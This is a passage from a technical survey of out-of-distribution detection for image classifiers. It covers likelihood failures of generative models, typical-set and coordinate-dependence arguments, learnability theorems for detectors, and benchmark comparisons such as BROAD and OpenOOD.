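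Σ (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α) · (exp(K²) − 1).

The sum runs over perpendicular directions, and K is the strength of the departure. With α = 0.05 and K = 2, a one-sided test designed for a single direction has a power of 64% in that direction. For these values, the inequality implies that any test has a power of 50% or more in at most 12 perpendicular directions, and a power barely above 5% in almost all of the infinitely many others.

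The bound limits detection of small departures much more than detection of large ones. At K = 5, the same calculation allows a power of 50% in about 17 billion directions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that house numbers are hard to distinguish from photographs of animals and vehicles. Janssen's advice to find out which alternatives a test detects best, and to choose a test that detects the ones that matter for the problem, still applies to detectors.

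Janssen's inequality holds for any sample size, including one, but a departure of strength K is a smaller change in the distribution when the sample is larger. With n observations, the change is of order K/√n. A fixed change therefore has a larger K, and is easier to detect, in a larger sample. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (2024) describes a test based on Wasserstein distance whose power approaches 100% as the number of test inputs m grows, as long as the distance between Q and P does not shrink as fast as 1/√m. A detector that judges one input at a time cannot combine evidence from several inputs.

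In the four-input example, ten inputs from Q never include the second or fourth input, whereas ten inputs from P all avoid them with a probability of only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A test that flags batches containing neither input therefore catches every batch from Q with almost no false alarms. Even the distribution restricted to accepted inputs becomes detectable with a large enough batch. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate has less than a 5% chance of flagging nothing in 59 inputs from P, so a batch of that size with no flags is suspicious.

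Larger batches do not help a test that uses only scores whose distribution is the same under P and Q. For example, a million likelihood scores from the four-input Q have the same distribution as a million from P. Batches are also useful only if the outliers arrive together. If one input in a thousand is a house number, the builder has no batch of house numbers to test.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, extract something like a sample from a single image using a normalising flow, a generative model that reversibly transforms images into random noise. If the flow is perfect, the 3,072 noise values it computes from a CIFAR-10 photograph behave like independent draws from a standard bell curve. They score an image by checking whether its values follow that curve and whether they are correlated in a regular pattern. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the score had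 an AUROC of 0.946 on house numbers and 0.671 on celebrity faces.

This test uses more of the information in a single image, but the image is still only one draw from Q. A perfect flow turns an ordinary frog photograph into ordinary noise, whether the photograph comes from P or from a source that produces only frogs. The test also checks only some of the properties of independent values, and Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that no single test detects every form of dependence.

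### Why likelihood does not escape

The four-input example shows that likelihood fails to detect some distributions even when P is known exactly. Likelihood seems to be the natural score because it depends only on P and not on a choice of features, but in practice it also fails on outliers that look nothing like the training data.

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher density to images of house numbers, by 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions the gap is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number gets about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical photograph. They found the same failure in three families of generative model. Models trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher density to handwritten digits, and flows trained on celebrities' faces or on ImageNet assigned higher density to house numbers. But a flow trained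 on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs.

The problem persists in newer models. Bomatter and colleagues trained a modern normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, and using its likelihood to detect images of house numbers gave an AUROC of only 0.105.

#### The typical-set explanation

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) attributes the failure to the difference between density and probability in high dimensions. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 values is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The all-zero image has the highest density, but practically every image drawn is at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from it, because there is so much more space at that distance than close to it. An input can therefore have a very high density even though the model would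 almost never generate it. The inputs that the model does generate have densities close to the average and form its typical set.

On this view, a detector should flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues' test compares the average of −log p(x) over a batch with its average on the training data, and flags the batch if the difference is large in either direction. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Wang, Dai and colleagues also start from the typical set in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), and argue that the failure of likelihood tests does not necessarily mean the model is badly calibrated.

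The typicality test has the same blind spots as likelihood because it uses only the input's likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found that, for a flow trained on celebrities' faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces. The average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 images was even closer to the training average than that of unseen faces, so no batch size would have helped. Blind spots of the kind in Zhang and colleagues' theorem can therefore occur, at least approximately, with ordinary datasets.

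Bomatter and colleagues tested detectors on single images, with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The typicality correction did better than plain likelihood on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.790, but worse on faces, where it had 0.421 and plain likelihood had 0.496.

#### The estimation-error explanation

Zhang and colleagues think the models are at fault. The typical-set explanation assumes that house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, and so that P could produce them. They find two consequences of this assumption implausible. If P and Q overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly. A wrong model of P can also detect outliers better than the true one. They demonstrated the second consequence by treating one trained flow as the true P and partially training another flow on images generated by the first. With faces as outliers, the true model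 had an AUROC of 0.96 and the partially trained one 0.98.

These consequences are less damaging than they seem, because a detector can make very few errors even when P and Q overlap. The lowest possible sum of a detector's false-alarm rate and its miss rate is one minus the total variation distance between P and Q. If house numbers have a tiny but positive probability under P, this sum can be negligible. When Q has no density, overlap may cause no errors at all. For example, the distribution on the diagonal lies entirely within the support of P, but a detector can still catch all of it without a false alarm.

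Their other objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For a long series of coin tosses, each with a 75% chance of heads, the typical set contains series with about 75% heads but not the all-heads series, which is the single most probable one. Replacing one of the typical series with the all-heads series would give a set of the same size that is slightly more probable, so small size and high probability are not enough to justify preferring the typical set.

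Zhang and colleagues instead suppose that images of house numbers lie outside the support of P and that the model wrongly gives them a high density, and they show how small this error can be. In an example where P is uniform over a million images and Q is uniform over 10,000 others, a model that moves 1% of the probability from the first group to the second gives each image from P a probability of 0.99 in a million and each image from Q a probability of one in a million. Every outlier is then more probable under the model than every in-distribution image, yet 99% of the images the model generates come from P. The average of −log p(x) on images from P rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255, which a builder could easily overlook. With only 100 outlier images, moving 0.01% of the probability would make each outlier as probable as the images from P were under the true distribution.

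This explanation requires outliers to occupy far less space than in-distribution images. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio of densities implies that images of house numbers occupy at most about 2⁻³³⁰⁰ of the space that photographs do, since otherwise the model would often generate them. Spread across all the colour values in an image, this is a difference of only about one bit per value. Zhang and colleagues consider such differences plausible because there are many more textured images than smooth ones.

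They also trained a generative model to give high likelihood to clothing and low likelihood to handwritten digits. Its AUROC on digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while its log-likelihood on unseen clothing fell only slightly, from −1,550 to −1,562. The same type of model can therefore represent a distribution that gives clothing higher likelihood than digits. But the model was trained on the same outliers it was tested on, so the experiment does not show that it would detect others.

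*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) provides further evidence that the models cause the failure. It found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and transformations that are not specific to the training images, and that changing the architecture improves detection. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) corrects the ranking without retraining by perturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble stored in-distribution examples. This adds similarity information that the likelihood alone did not provide.

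The success of typicality tests does not settle the dispute. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a test would also help if the model gave outliers too high a density, because the outliers' likelihoods would then be far from the training average. The two sides disagree about what density a perfect model of photographs would give an image of a house number, and nobody has such a model to check.

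#### Densities depend on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that likelihood would be unreliable even with a perfect model. A density measures probability per unit of volume, so stretching part of the space lowers the density there and squeezing it raises the density. For a reversible change of coordinates z = f(x), the new density is

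p(z) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f and its determinant measures how much f expands volume near x.

Suppose that each image has a single brightness value between 0 and 1, and that 90% of images fall in the darker half. If brightness is uniform within each half, the density is 1.8 for dark images and 0.2 for bright ones, so a likelihood detector flags bright images first. Another scale from 0 to 1 could stretch the darker half to 95% of the range and shrink the brighter half to 5%. The densities would then be about 0.95 and 2, and the detector would flag dark images first, even though the images and their probabilities are the same.

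Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter density scores in almost any way. If a density is positive everywhere on a convex space, they can choose new coordinates in which it matches any continuous score that stays above some positive number. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that, given unlimited data, whether an input is an outlier should not depend on how it is recorded. Neither density scoring nor typicality tests satisfy this principle.

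Their example in ordinary pixel coordinates is a nearly black picture with a few white pixels, which a person would pick out as the outliers. The black pixels are spread across a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, which are nearly identical, so the two groups have the same density. Both methods flag a particular shade of dark grey instead of the white pixels.

Le Lan and Dinh concede that their proof does not apply directly to discrete data. Digital images have a fixed set of possible values, so a model can give each image a probability, and renaming the images does not change their probabilities. But Le Lan and Dinh argue that someone still had to choose how to divide the world into discrete values, for instance when setting up the camera or reducing the resolution.

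A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because the volume factor cancels, but it requires a second distribution, which is a guess about the outliers. Le Lan and Dinh note that an older interpretation treats likelihood as such a ratio, with a uniform distribution as the guess. On that interpretation, likelihood in pixel coordinates is the best score for detecting random static. A score suited to static can be expected to do badly on house numbers, which are much smoother than most photographs.

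### Whether these out-distributions matter

The strongest reply to the impossibility proofs is that they use out-distributions nobody wants a detector to catch. Zhang and colleagues construct a Q with the same support as P. Restricting P to the inputs a detector accepts gives a Q whose inputs all come from P, so none is out of place on its own. The proofs show that no detector can catch every distribution other than P, but not that a detector must miss X-rays or images of house numbers.

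If the supports are disjoint and P is known exactly, a detector can catch every out-of-distribution input by flagging everything outside the support of P. This rule still works after a change of coordinates, because points outside the support stay outside it. Seleznova and colleagues therefore redefine the detector's task as finding the support of P, and derive a certificate for inputs outside it. They also define P as the distribution of inputs that the model can classify correctly, which is a considerable change from defining it as the distribution that produced the training data.

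Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical of disjoint supports because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs gives every possible image a positive density. The resulting overlap need not make detection much harder. Noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 55. If every noiseless house number is at least 200 away from every noiseless photograph that P can produce, a detector that knew all those photographs could flag any image more than 100 away from the nearest one. It would almost never make a mistake, even though the supports overlap.

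The objection is stronger for near outliers. If P can produce some images of pickup trucks, even a detector built with exact knowledge of P cannot identify which of those images came from another source. The builder must then accept some errors or decide that those images are not outliers.

Nobody comes close to knowing P exactly, either. The flows in these experiments give every image a positive density, so a rule that flags images with a density of zero would never flag anything. Zhang and colleagues explain that maximum-likelihood training encourages this because it heavily penalises a model for giving too little density to an image that P can produce, which favours distributions that spread too widely. A builder has to infer P's support from a finite set of photographs, and Garov and Chaudhuri prove that disjoint supports alone do not make this possible if P and Q can vary freely enough.

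## Assumptions under which a detector can be learned

Learning theorists study when training samples alone are enough to build a good detector. A learner is a procedure that receives samples from P, but no outliers, and returns a detector. The theorist fixes a collection of permitted pairs (P, Q), and the learner receives no other information about which pair applies. For every permitted pair, the detector's risk must be within ε of the lowest achievable risk with probability at least 1 − δ.

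Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, depending only on ε and δ, suffices for all permitted pairs. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner may keep drawing samples until it has enough, so the number can depend on P.

Suppose that P produces k different images with equal probability, nobody knows k, and every other image is an outlier. The learner can accept the images it has received and flag all others. A thousand samples are plenty if k is 10, but if k is a million, the detector flags at least 99.9% of in-distribution inputs. Every other fixed sample size also fails for a large enough k, so detection is not uniformly learnable. It is non-uniformly learnable, because the learner can keep collecting data until its detector flags few fresh samples from P. This is less useful to a builder, who knows that data collection will end but can't know in advance how many samples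 it will take.

### Overlapping supports

Fang and colleagues require the learner to do well whatever the share α of outliers among the inputs. They prove that this is possible only if every permitted pair satisfies

lowest risk at α = (1 − α) · (lowest false-alarm rate) + α · (lowest miss rate),

where the miss rate is the share of outliers accepted and each minimum is over the detectors available to the learner. Flagging nothing gives a false-alarm rate of zero, and flagging everything gives a miss rate of zero. If both options are available, the right-hand side is zero, and some detector must therefore be able to separate P from Q perfectly.

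When in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs overlap, no learner trained only on in-distribution samples can find the lowest-risk detector for every proportion of outliers, α. Suppose in-distribution inputs follow P, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and outliers follow Q, which is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. Half of each distribution lies in the shared region. If α is 10%, accepting inputs in that region gives a risk of 0.05 and flagging them gives 0.45. If α is 90%, the two risks swap. Samples from P contain no information about α, so the learner can't determine which choice has the lower risk. Fang and colleagues conclude that no learner succeeds on all pairs of distributions, except in the trivial case where it has only one detection rule to choose from. They prove a similar result for AUROC.

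### Disjoint supports

Requiring disjoint supports removes this conflict but does not make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues first proved this for sets of detectors with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the detectors in the set can divide into flagged and accepted in every possible way. A finite VC dimension guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning, but here it rules learnability out if at least one detector in the set flags any given input and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept.

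Garov and Chaudhuri prove that even non-uniform learning is impossible, whatever detectors are available. Suppose that P is uniform between 0 and 1. Cut a tiny gap in this interval, move the gap's probability to a distant point, and let Q always produce the same value inside the gap. If the gap has a width of one in a million and the learner draws 1,000 samples, there is a 99.9% chance that none would have fallen in the gap, so the samples look the same with and without it. To catch the outlier, the learner must usually flag that value. But the gap could be anywhere, so the learner must flag most of the interval, which causes false alarms when there is no gap. No learner can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) for every pair of P and Q, which is 25% when half of the inputs are outliers.

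This argument also disproves a conjecture in an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' paper, which held that detection is learnable if the available detectors are learnable in the ordinary sense and include a good one for every pair. The counterexample needs only detectors that each accept the whole interval except for one point, a class with a VC dimension of 1.

The proof uses a continuous range of inputs, but the number of possible digital images is finite. Fang and colleagues show that this makes detection learnable under disjoint supports for detectors built on standard neural networks, if the network is large enough. However, the required sample is far too large to collect. Garov and Chaudhuri's version of the "no free lunch" theorem implies that with N samples and at least 3N possible inputs, some pair of distributions leaves a risk of at least 25% when half of the inputs are outliers.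 There are about 10^7398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so even 10^7397 training photographs would not guarantee a lower risk.

The network would also be extremely large. Fang and colleagues prove that, when P has a single class, the available detectors must include every possible way of dividing the inputs, except perhaps flagging all of them. Their theorem for AUROC rules out learnability for a family of scores with a VC dimension of one billion, for example, if there are a trillion or more possible inputs.

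They also prove that if P comes from a finite list and the set of inputs is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each P has a single detector that comes close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate for every Q paired with it. Fang and colleagues consider a finite list realistic because researchers have only finitely many datasets. But if the list contains only one P, the theorem allows a learner that ignores its samples and returns a detector designed for that P, which does not help someone building a detector from photographs whose distribution is unknown.

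### Accepting only what is safe

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a cautious learner that considers every permitted pair of P and Q whose P could have produced the training samples. It accepts an input only if the input lies outside the support of Q in all of these pairs. The true pair is among them, so the detector never accepts an outlier. Its only errors are false alarms, and its risk becomes small only if the accepted region grows to cover nearly all of P as samples accumulate.

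The idea is much older than the literature on out-of-distribution detection. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trace it to work from 1987 on learning a concept from positive examples alone. The learner in that work accepts only the intersection of all the concepts that contain the examples. If the concepts are intervals, it accepts everything between the smallest and the largest example. A collection of concepts is learnable with one sample size exactly when the collection of finite intersections of its concepts has a finite VC dimension.

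The intersection may not belong to the original collection, which is a problem if the builder needs a detector of a particular form. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, the permitted concepts are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3. After seeing only ones and twos, the safe answer is {1, 2}, which is not permitted. A learner can instead return {1, 2, i} with i chosen at random from N values, so that any given outlier is accepted with probability at most 1/N. Ben-David and colleagues show that this approach works in general exactly when the VC dimension is finite and every sample has a suitable list of permitted concepts. Only a small fraction of the concepts on the list may contain any given point outside the intersection, and the list's length must not depend on the sample.

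For robustness to any input, this guarantee is much weaker than the cautious learner's. If N is 100, the detector has at least a 99% chance of catching any outlier fixed in advance. But anyone who inspects the finished detector can find the value of i that it accepts and send only that. The cautious learner's detector catches every permitted outlier, even one chosen after training.

### A fixed distance between the supports

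The cautious learner becomes simple if every outlier lies more than a known distance τ from the support of P. No outlier can then be within τ of a training sample, so the learner accepts everything within that distance of a sample and flags the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this makes detection non-uniformly learnable. To prove uniform learnability, they also assume a known limit on the diameter of P's support. Without that limit, P could occupy any number of widely separated places, as in the example with k images.

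Suppose the in-distribution data fill a unit cube in d dimensions, and every outlier lies more than 0.1 outside the cube in at least one coordinate. The detector accepts an input if some training sample differs from it by at most 0.1 in every coordinate, and rejects it otherwise. Divide the cube into cells of side 0.1. If each cell contains a training sample, every in-distribution input shares a cell with one, so the detector raises no false alarms.

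| Dimensions | Cells | Average number of random samples needed to hit every cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 100 | 519 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 236 billion |

The last column assumes uniform data, and it is larger because random samples often land in a cell that already has one.

Having a sample in every cell is enough to cover the cube, but it isn't necessary. Even so, the detector accepts only a cube of side 0.2 around each sample, so covering ten dimensions takes at least 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, samples. Allowing a 5% false-alarm rate lowers this minimum only to about 9.3 million. With 50,000 samples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the detector would accept at most 0.5% of the cube. It would still catch every outlier, but it would be useless because it would also flag at least 99.5% of in-distribution inputs.

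Garov and Chaudhuri also count cells in their general proof. With M cells and N samples, the probability of a false-alarm rate above ε is at most M · exp(−εN/M). They bound M by (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ for a support of diameter R in n dimensions. The theorem applies to images because their colour values are bounded, but the bound on M is too large to be useful for photographs. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and a τ of one tenth of the diameter, it is about 10^9353, far more than the number of possible images.

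Far fewer samples are enough if the data have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few underlying quantities determine all the coordinates. Suppose ten coordinates depend on two settings, such as an object's angle and the brightness of the light, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If changing both settings by at most 0.1 never changes any coordinate by more than 0.1, the settings can be divided into 100 cells, each 0.1 wide, and one sample per cell is enough. If the coordinates can change five times as fast, the cells must be five times narrower, and 2,500 samples are enough. The detector does not need the settings as input, because it measures distance in the original ten coordinates. Cells with zero probability under P need no samples.

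The number of cells still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. If photographs varied independently in 20 ways, there would be 10²⁰ cells at the same resolution. The fixed-distance detector is therefore practical only when the intrinsic dimension is very small or a coarse grid is enough.

### Smooth densities and convex supports

Near outliers may lie arbitrarily close to the support of P, so requiring outliers to be a fixed distance from it is too strict. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is still learnable if the supports of P and Q are disjoint and either P or Q has a sufficiently smooth density. This density f must satisfy the Hölder condition |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ, and the learner must know C and γ.

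If Q has a smooth density that is zero on the support of P, that density must stay low just outside the support. In one dimension with C = γ = 1, a stretch of length 0.1 next to the support of P contains at most 0.5% of the outliers. The learner divides the space into small cells and accepts those that contain a training sample, so it misses a few outliers near the edge of the support.

If P is smooth, its density must decrease near the support of Q. The learner then accepts only cells that contain many samples. Under this assumption, Q can be any distribution whose support is disjoint from P's, even one concentrated on a single image. Assuming that Q is smooth would exclude that case.

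In both cases, uniform learnability again requires bounded support. Without a bound, the learner can first draw enough samples to find a ball that contains most of P. With ε = δ = 0.05, about 148 samples give a 97.5% chance that the ball contains at least 97.5% of P, in any number of dimensions. Most of the samples are needed to fill the ball, and their number depends on the ball's size, which isn't known in advance.

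Another natural assumption is that the support of P is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. The cautious learner then accepts the convex hull of the training samples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. This works uniformly in one dimension but can fail completely in two. If P puts almost all of its probability on the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample touches that edge only at the sampled points, so the detector flags almost every new input from P.

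If P has a density, it can't concentrate on an edge of zero area, and the hull works given enough samples, but no fixed number of samples is enough for every such P. Suppose 95% of P is spread equally among tiny regions at the corners of a polygon with 1,000 corners. A hundred samples leave at least 900 corners unseen, so the detector flags at least 85% of in-distribution inputs.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
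|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | If P's support is bounded |
| Disjoint supports, P or Q smooth | Yes | If P's support is bounded |
| Disjoint supports, P's support convex, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and P has a density | Yes | No, even if P's support is bounded |

### Limiting where outliers can concentrate

Fang and colleagues obtain another positive result using a reference measure μ, which assigns a volume to every region of inputs. They require an equal mixture of P and Q to have a density relative to μ between 1/b and b throughout the space. Detection is then learnable if the total volume is finite, the available detectors have limited flexibility, and for each permitted pair of P and Q, at least one of these detectors makes no errors.

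The lower limit on the density means that any region without in-distribution inputs must contain outliers. A learner can therefore choose, among the detectors that accept every training sample, one that accepts the least volume. Suppose this detector has a false-alarm rate of ε. Since P has a density of at least 2/b on its support, the part of this support that the detector wrongly flags has a volume of at most bε/2. The detector accepts no more volume than the support of P contains, so the volume it wrongly accepts is also at most bε/2. Q has a density of at most 2b in that volume, so the miss rate is at most b²ε. With b = 3 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector misses at most 9% of outliers.

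House numbers don't satisfy this assumption if μ is ordinary volume in pixel space, because they and the CIFAR-10 photographs together occupy almost none of that space.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, drop the lower limit but give the learner samples from a reference distribution R. They require the share of test inputs in any set S to be at most R(S)^(1/q)/σ, for known constants q and σ. Under these assumptions, every collection of finite VC dimension V can be learned from roughly (V + log(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) samples each of P and R, whereas positive-only learning without such assumptions fails even when the positive region is one side of an unknown straight line in the plane.

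For a detector, R could be a large collection of unlabelled images. If half of the collection came from the same mixture of familiar inputs and outliers that the deployed system will receive, the condition would hold with q = 1 and σ = 0.5, whatever the other half contained. Halving the permitted error would then take about four times as many samples. But if the collection contains no X-rays and the system receives some, the condition fails. The builder no longer has to identify the outliers in the collection, but still has to make sure it covers the outliers the system will receive.

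### Whether real data satisfy the assumptions

Fang and colleagues take their theory to show that detection is learnable for images when outliers clearly differ from the training data in content and style. This requires the outliers to be separated from the support of P by a fixed distance. Some evidence shows such gaps between known classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the smallest distance between training images of different classes in four datasets, with distance defined as the largest difference in any coordinate. The gaps were three to seven times the size of the perturbations that researchers usually test. For house numbers, the smallest gap after three faulty examples were removed was 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 24 of 255 brightness levels. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images from different Tiny ImageNet classes are typically also a non-zero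 distance apart in the internal features of several networks.

These measurements make separation plausible, but they compare only classes the researchers already had. The smallest gap in a sample is also just an upper bound on the gap between the supports, since a larger sample could contain a closer pair.

The fixed-distance detector also needs more than a gap, because it works only if new in-distribution images are close to the training images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that an image is far from the rest of its own class as well as from every other class. Suppose that all outliers are more than 0.3 from the support of P, but a typical new frog photograph is 0.4 from its nearest training photograph. A detector with a radius of 0.3 catches every outlier but also wrongly flags most new frog photographs. Testing the detector on in-distribution photographs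 kept out of training would reveal this problem, but not how far away outliers from unlisted sources are.

The other assumptions are no easier to check. A finite set of photographs isn't enough to establish that a density is smooth at every scale, or to determine the constants the learner needs. Convexity in pixel space is implausible, because the average of a frog photograph and a truck photograph is a double exposure that CIFAR-10 would not contain. With text, even choosing a distance is difficult, because a restaurant review can differ from a film review by a few words, while two film reviews may have hardly any words in common.

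The theorems also don't explain why practical detectors work as well as they do. Fang and colleagues present their results as theoretical support for classifier-confidence scores, but the theorems show only that some learning procedure succeeds with detectors of that form, not that ordinary classifier training does. The support is more direct for nearest-neighbour detectors, which Fang and colleagues state are consistent when inputs are bounded and outliers keep a fixed distance from in-distribution inputs. Consistency means that the error approaches zero as the sample grows, but making the error small may take far more photographs than anyone has.

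Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results generally fall short of explaining why detectors succeed across applications and benchmarks. One reason may be that practical detectors have information that the learners in these theorems lack. A network pre-trained on millions of other images has been trained on more than samples from P, and its features may already separate frogs from X-rays. Another possible reason is that photographs have far more structure than a minimum distance or a smooth density describes. A detector that uses this structure may need far fewer samples than the worst case requires, but only for outliers that the structure helps to distinguish.

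## Tests on collections of outlier datasets

The theorems do not show how well practical detectors work, so researchers measure it. In the standard experiment, they train a classifier on one dataset and compute detector scores for new images from that dataset and for images from several outlier datasets. They report an AUROC, or an error rate at a chosen threshold, for each outlier dataset, and usually the average across these datasets.

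Zhang and colleagues run this experiment in OpenOOD v1.5 with four choices of training data.

| Training data | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet, or 200 of its 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

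The ImageNet groups depend on how well existing detectors perform, so a dataset could move from near to far if detectors improved. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images.

Many detectors have settings to tune. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 test photographs and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for tuning, and for ImageNet they use 1,763 outliers from OpenImage-O. The tuning outliers belong to different classes from the test outliers, but one of the test datasets in each experiment comes from the same source as the tuning outliers.

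Most papers report the "false-positive rate at 95%", which can differ greatly depending on which class counts as positive. Suppose a detector scores 90% of outliers above every in-distribution input and the other 10% below every in-distribution input. Its AUROC is 0.9 under either convention. If in-distribution inputs are positive, the false-positive rate is 10%, because the detector accepts only the low-scoring outliers. If outliers are positive, the detector must flag half of the low-scoring outliers to catch 95% of all outliers. Every in-distribution input scores higher than those, so the detector flags them all and the rate is 100%.

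*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) and *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* treat in-distribution inputs as positive, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive.

### What a sample from one source establishes

Suppose a detector misses a share m of the images from some source. The probability that it misses none of n images drawn independently from that source is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate:

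m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a detector catches all 10,000 house-number images in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate for such images is about 3 in 10,000. A detector with a higher miss rate would catch all of them less than 5% of the time. If the test has only 100 images and the detector catches them all, the limit is about 3%.

The formula assumes that the images are independent. Digits cropped from the same photograph of a front door are not independent, so 10,000 such crops contain less information than 10,000 crops from separate photographs. The limit also applies only to the source of the images, so the detector's miss rate on X-rays could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

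Small samples also make false-alarm rates uncertain. Krumpl and colleagues collected their images with an industrial machine that sorts small objects such as nuts and grain. They argue that throwing away 5% of good produce is usually unacceptable, so they also report results at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Setting a threshold accurately for that rate takes many in-distribution images, because only 1% of them lie above it. Their largest test set has about 104,400 in-distribution images, with 1,044 above the threshold. Their smallest has about 2,700, with only 27 above the threshold, so a threshold that flags 1% of that sample could plausibly flag from 0.6% to 1.4% of new images.

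### Rankings change with the type of outlier

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared popular detectors, including classifier confidence and Mahalanobis distance, on 16 pairs of in-distribution and outlier datasets. None was consistently better than the others, so the detector that does best on a few outlier datasets may not be the best on other datasets.

Most of the datasets in such comparisons contain new classes of object. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, suspected that detectors had become specialised in this one type of outlier. They built BROAD, a benchmark of twelve datasets that covers five types, with ImageNet as the training data:

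- new classes, from three standard datasets
- ImageNet photographs with small perturbations, computed by two methods to fool a classifier
- synthetic pictures of ImageNet classes from two image generators
- ImageNet photographs with strong blur, noise, snow or changed brightness
- photographs that show at least two different ImageNet classes

The table gives the AUROC of several detectors on a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier.

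| Detector | New classes | Perturbed | Synthetic | Corrupted | Two or more classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 | 0.738 |
| GradNorm | 0.909 | 0.652 | 0.722 | 0.850 | 0.696 | 0.766 |
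| Combination of eight scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 | 0.844 |

Using all layers of the network makes the Mahalanobis detector much better at finding perturbed and corrupted photographs. But the detector then rates photographs that each show two known objects as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC far below chance. The classifier's confidence is relatively good at detecting these photographs, probably because the classifier divides its probability between two valid labels.

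The photographs of several objects came from a different collection than ImageNet, so detectors might have been responding to the source. Guille-Escuret and colleagues checked this with photographs from the other collection that show only one of the selected classes. Every existing detector performed close to chance on these, which suggests that the detectors had been responding to the second object.

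Of the 17 existing scores tested on the vision transformer, GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, had the highest worst-case AUROC, 0.652. The combined detector raises this to 0.733. It fits a mixture of ten bell-shaped distributions to the scores that eight detectors give to correctly classified ImageNet photographs, and flags any input with an improbable combination of scores, even if none of the scores is unusual alone.

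The improvement was smaller on ResNet-50, an older type of network. The combination with the best average there had a worst result of 0.608, about the same as the best single detector's 0.609. The ranking of the existing detectors also changed. The last-layer Mahalanobis detector had the best average among them on the vision transformer but the third worst on ResNet-50.

BROAD rewards detectors for flagging blurred and snowy ImageNet photographs. The "full-spectrum" tests in OpenOOD v1.5 count such photographs as in-distribution and penalise detectors that flag them. A detector that ignored all corruption would do badly on BROAD and well on the full-spectrum tests, so averaging the two results would make little sense.

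### Rankings change with the classifier

A post-hoc detector depends on the classifier whose outputs or features it uses. *One Model, Many Behaviors* isolates the effect of the training method by comparing 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. For example, some were trained with blended images and others with adversarially perturbed images.

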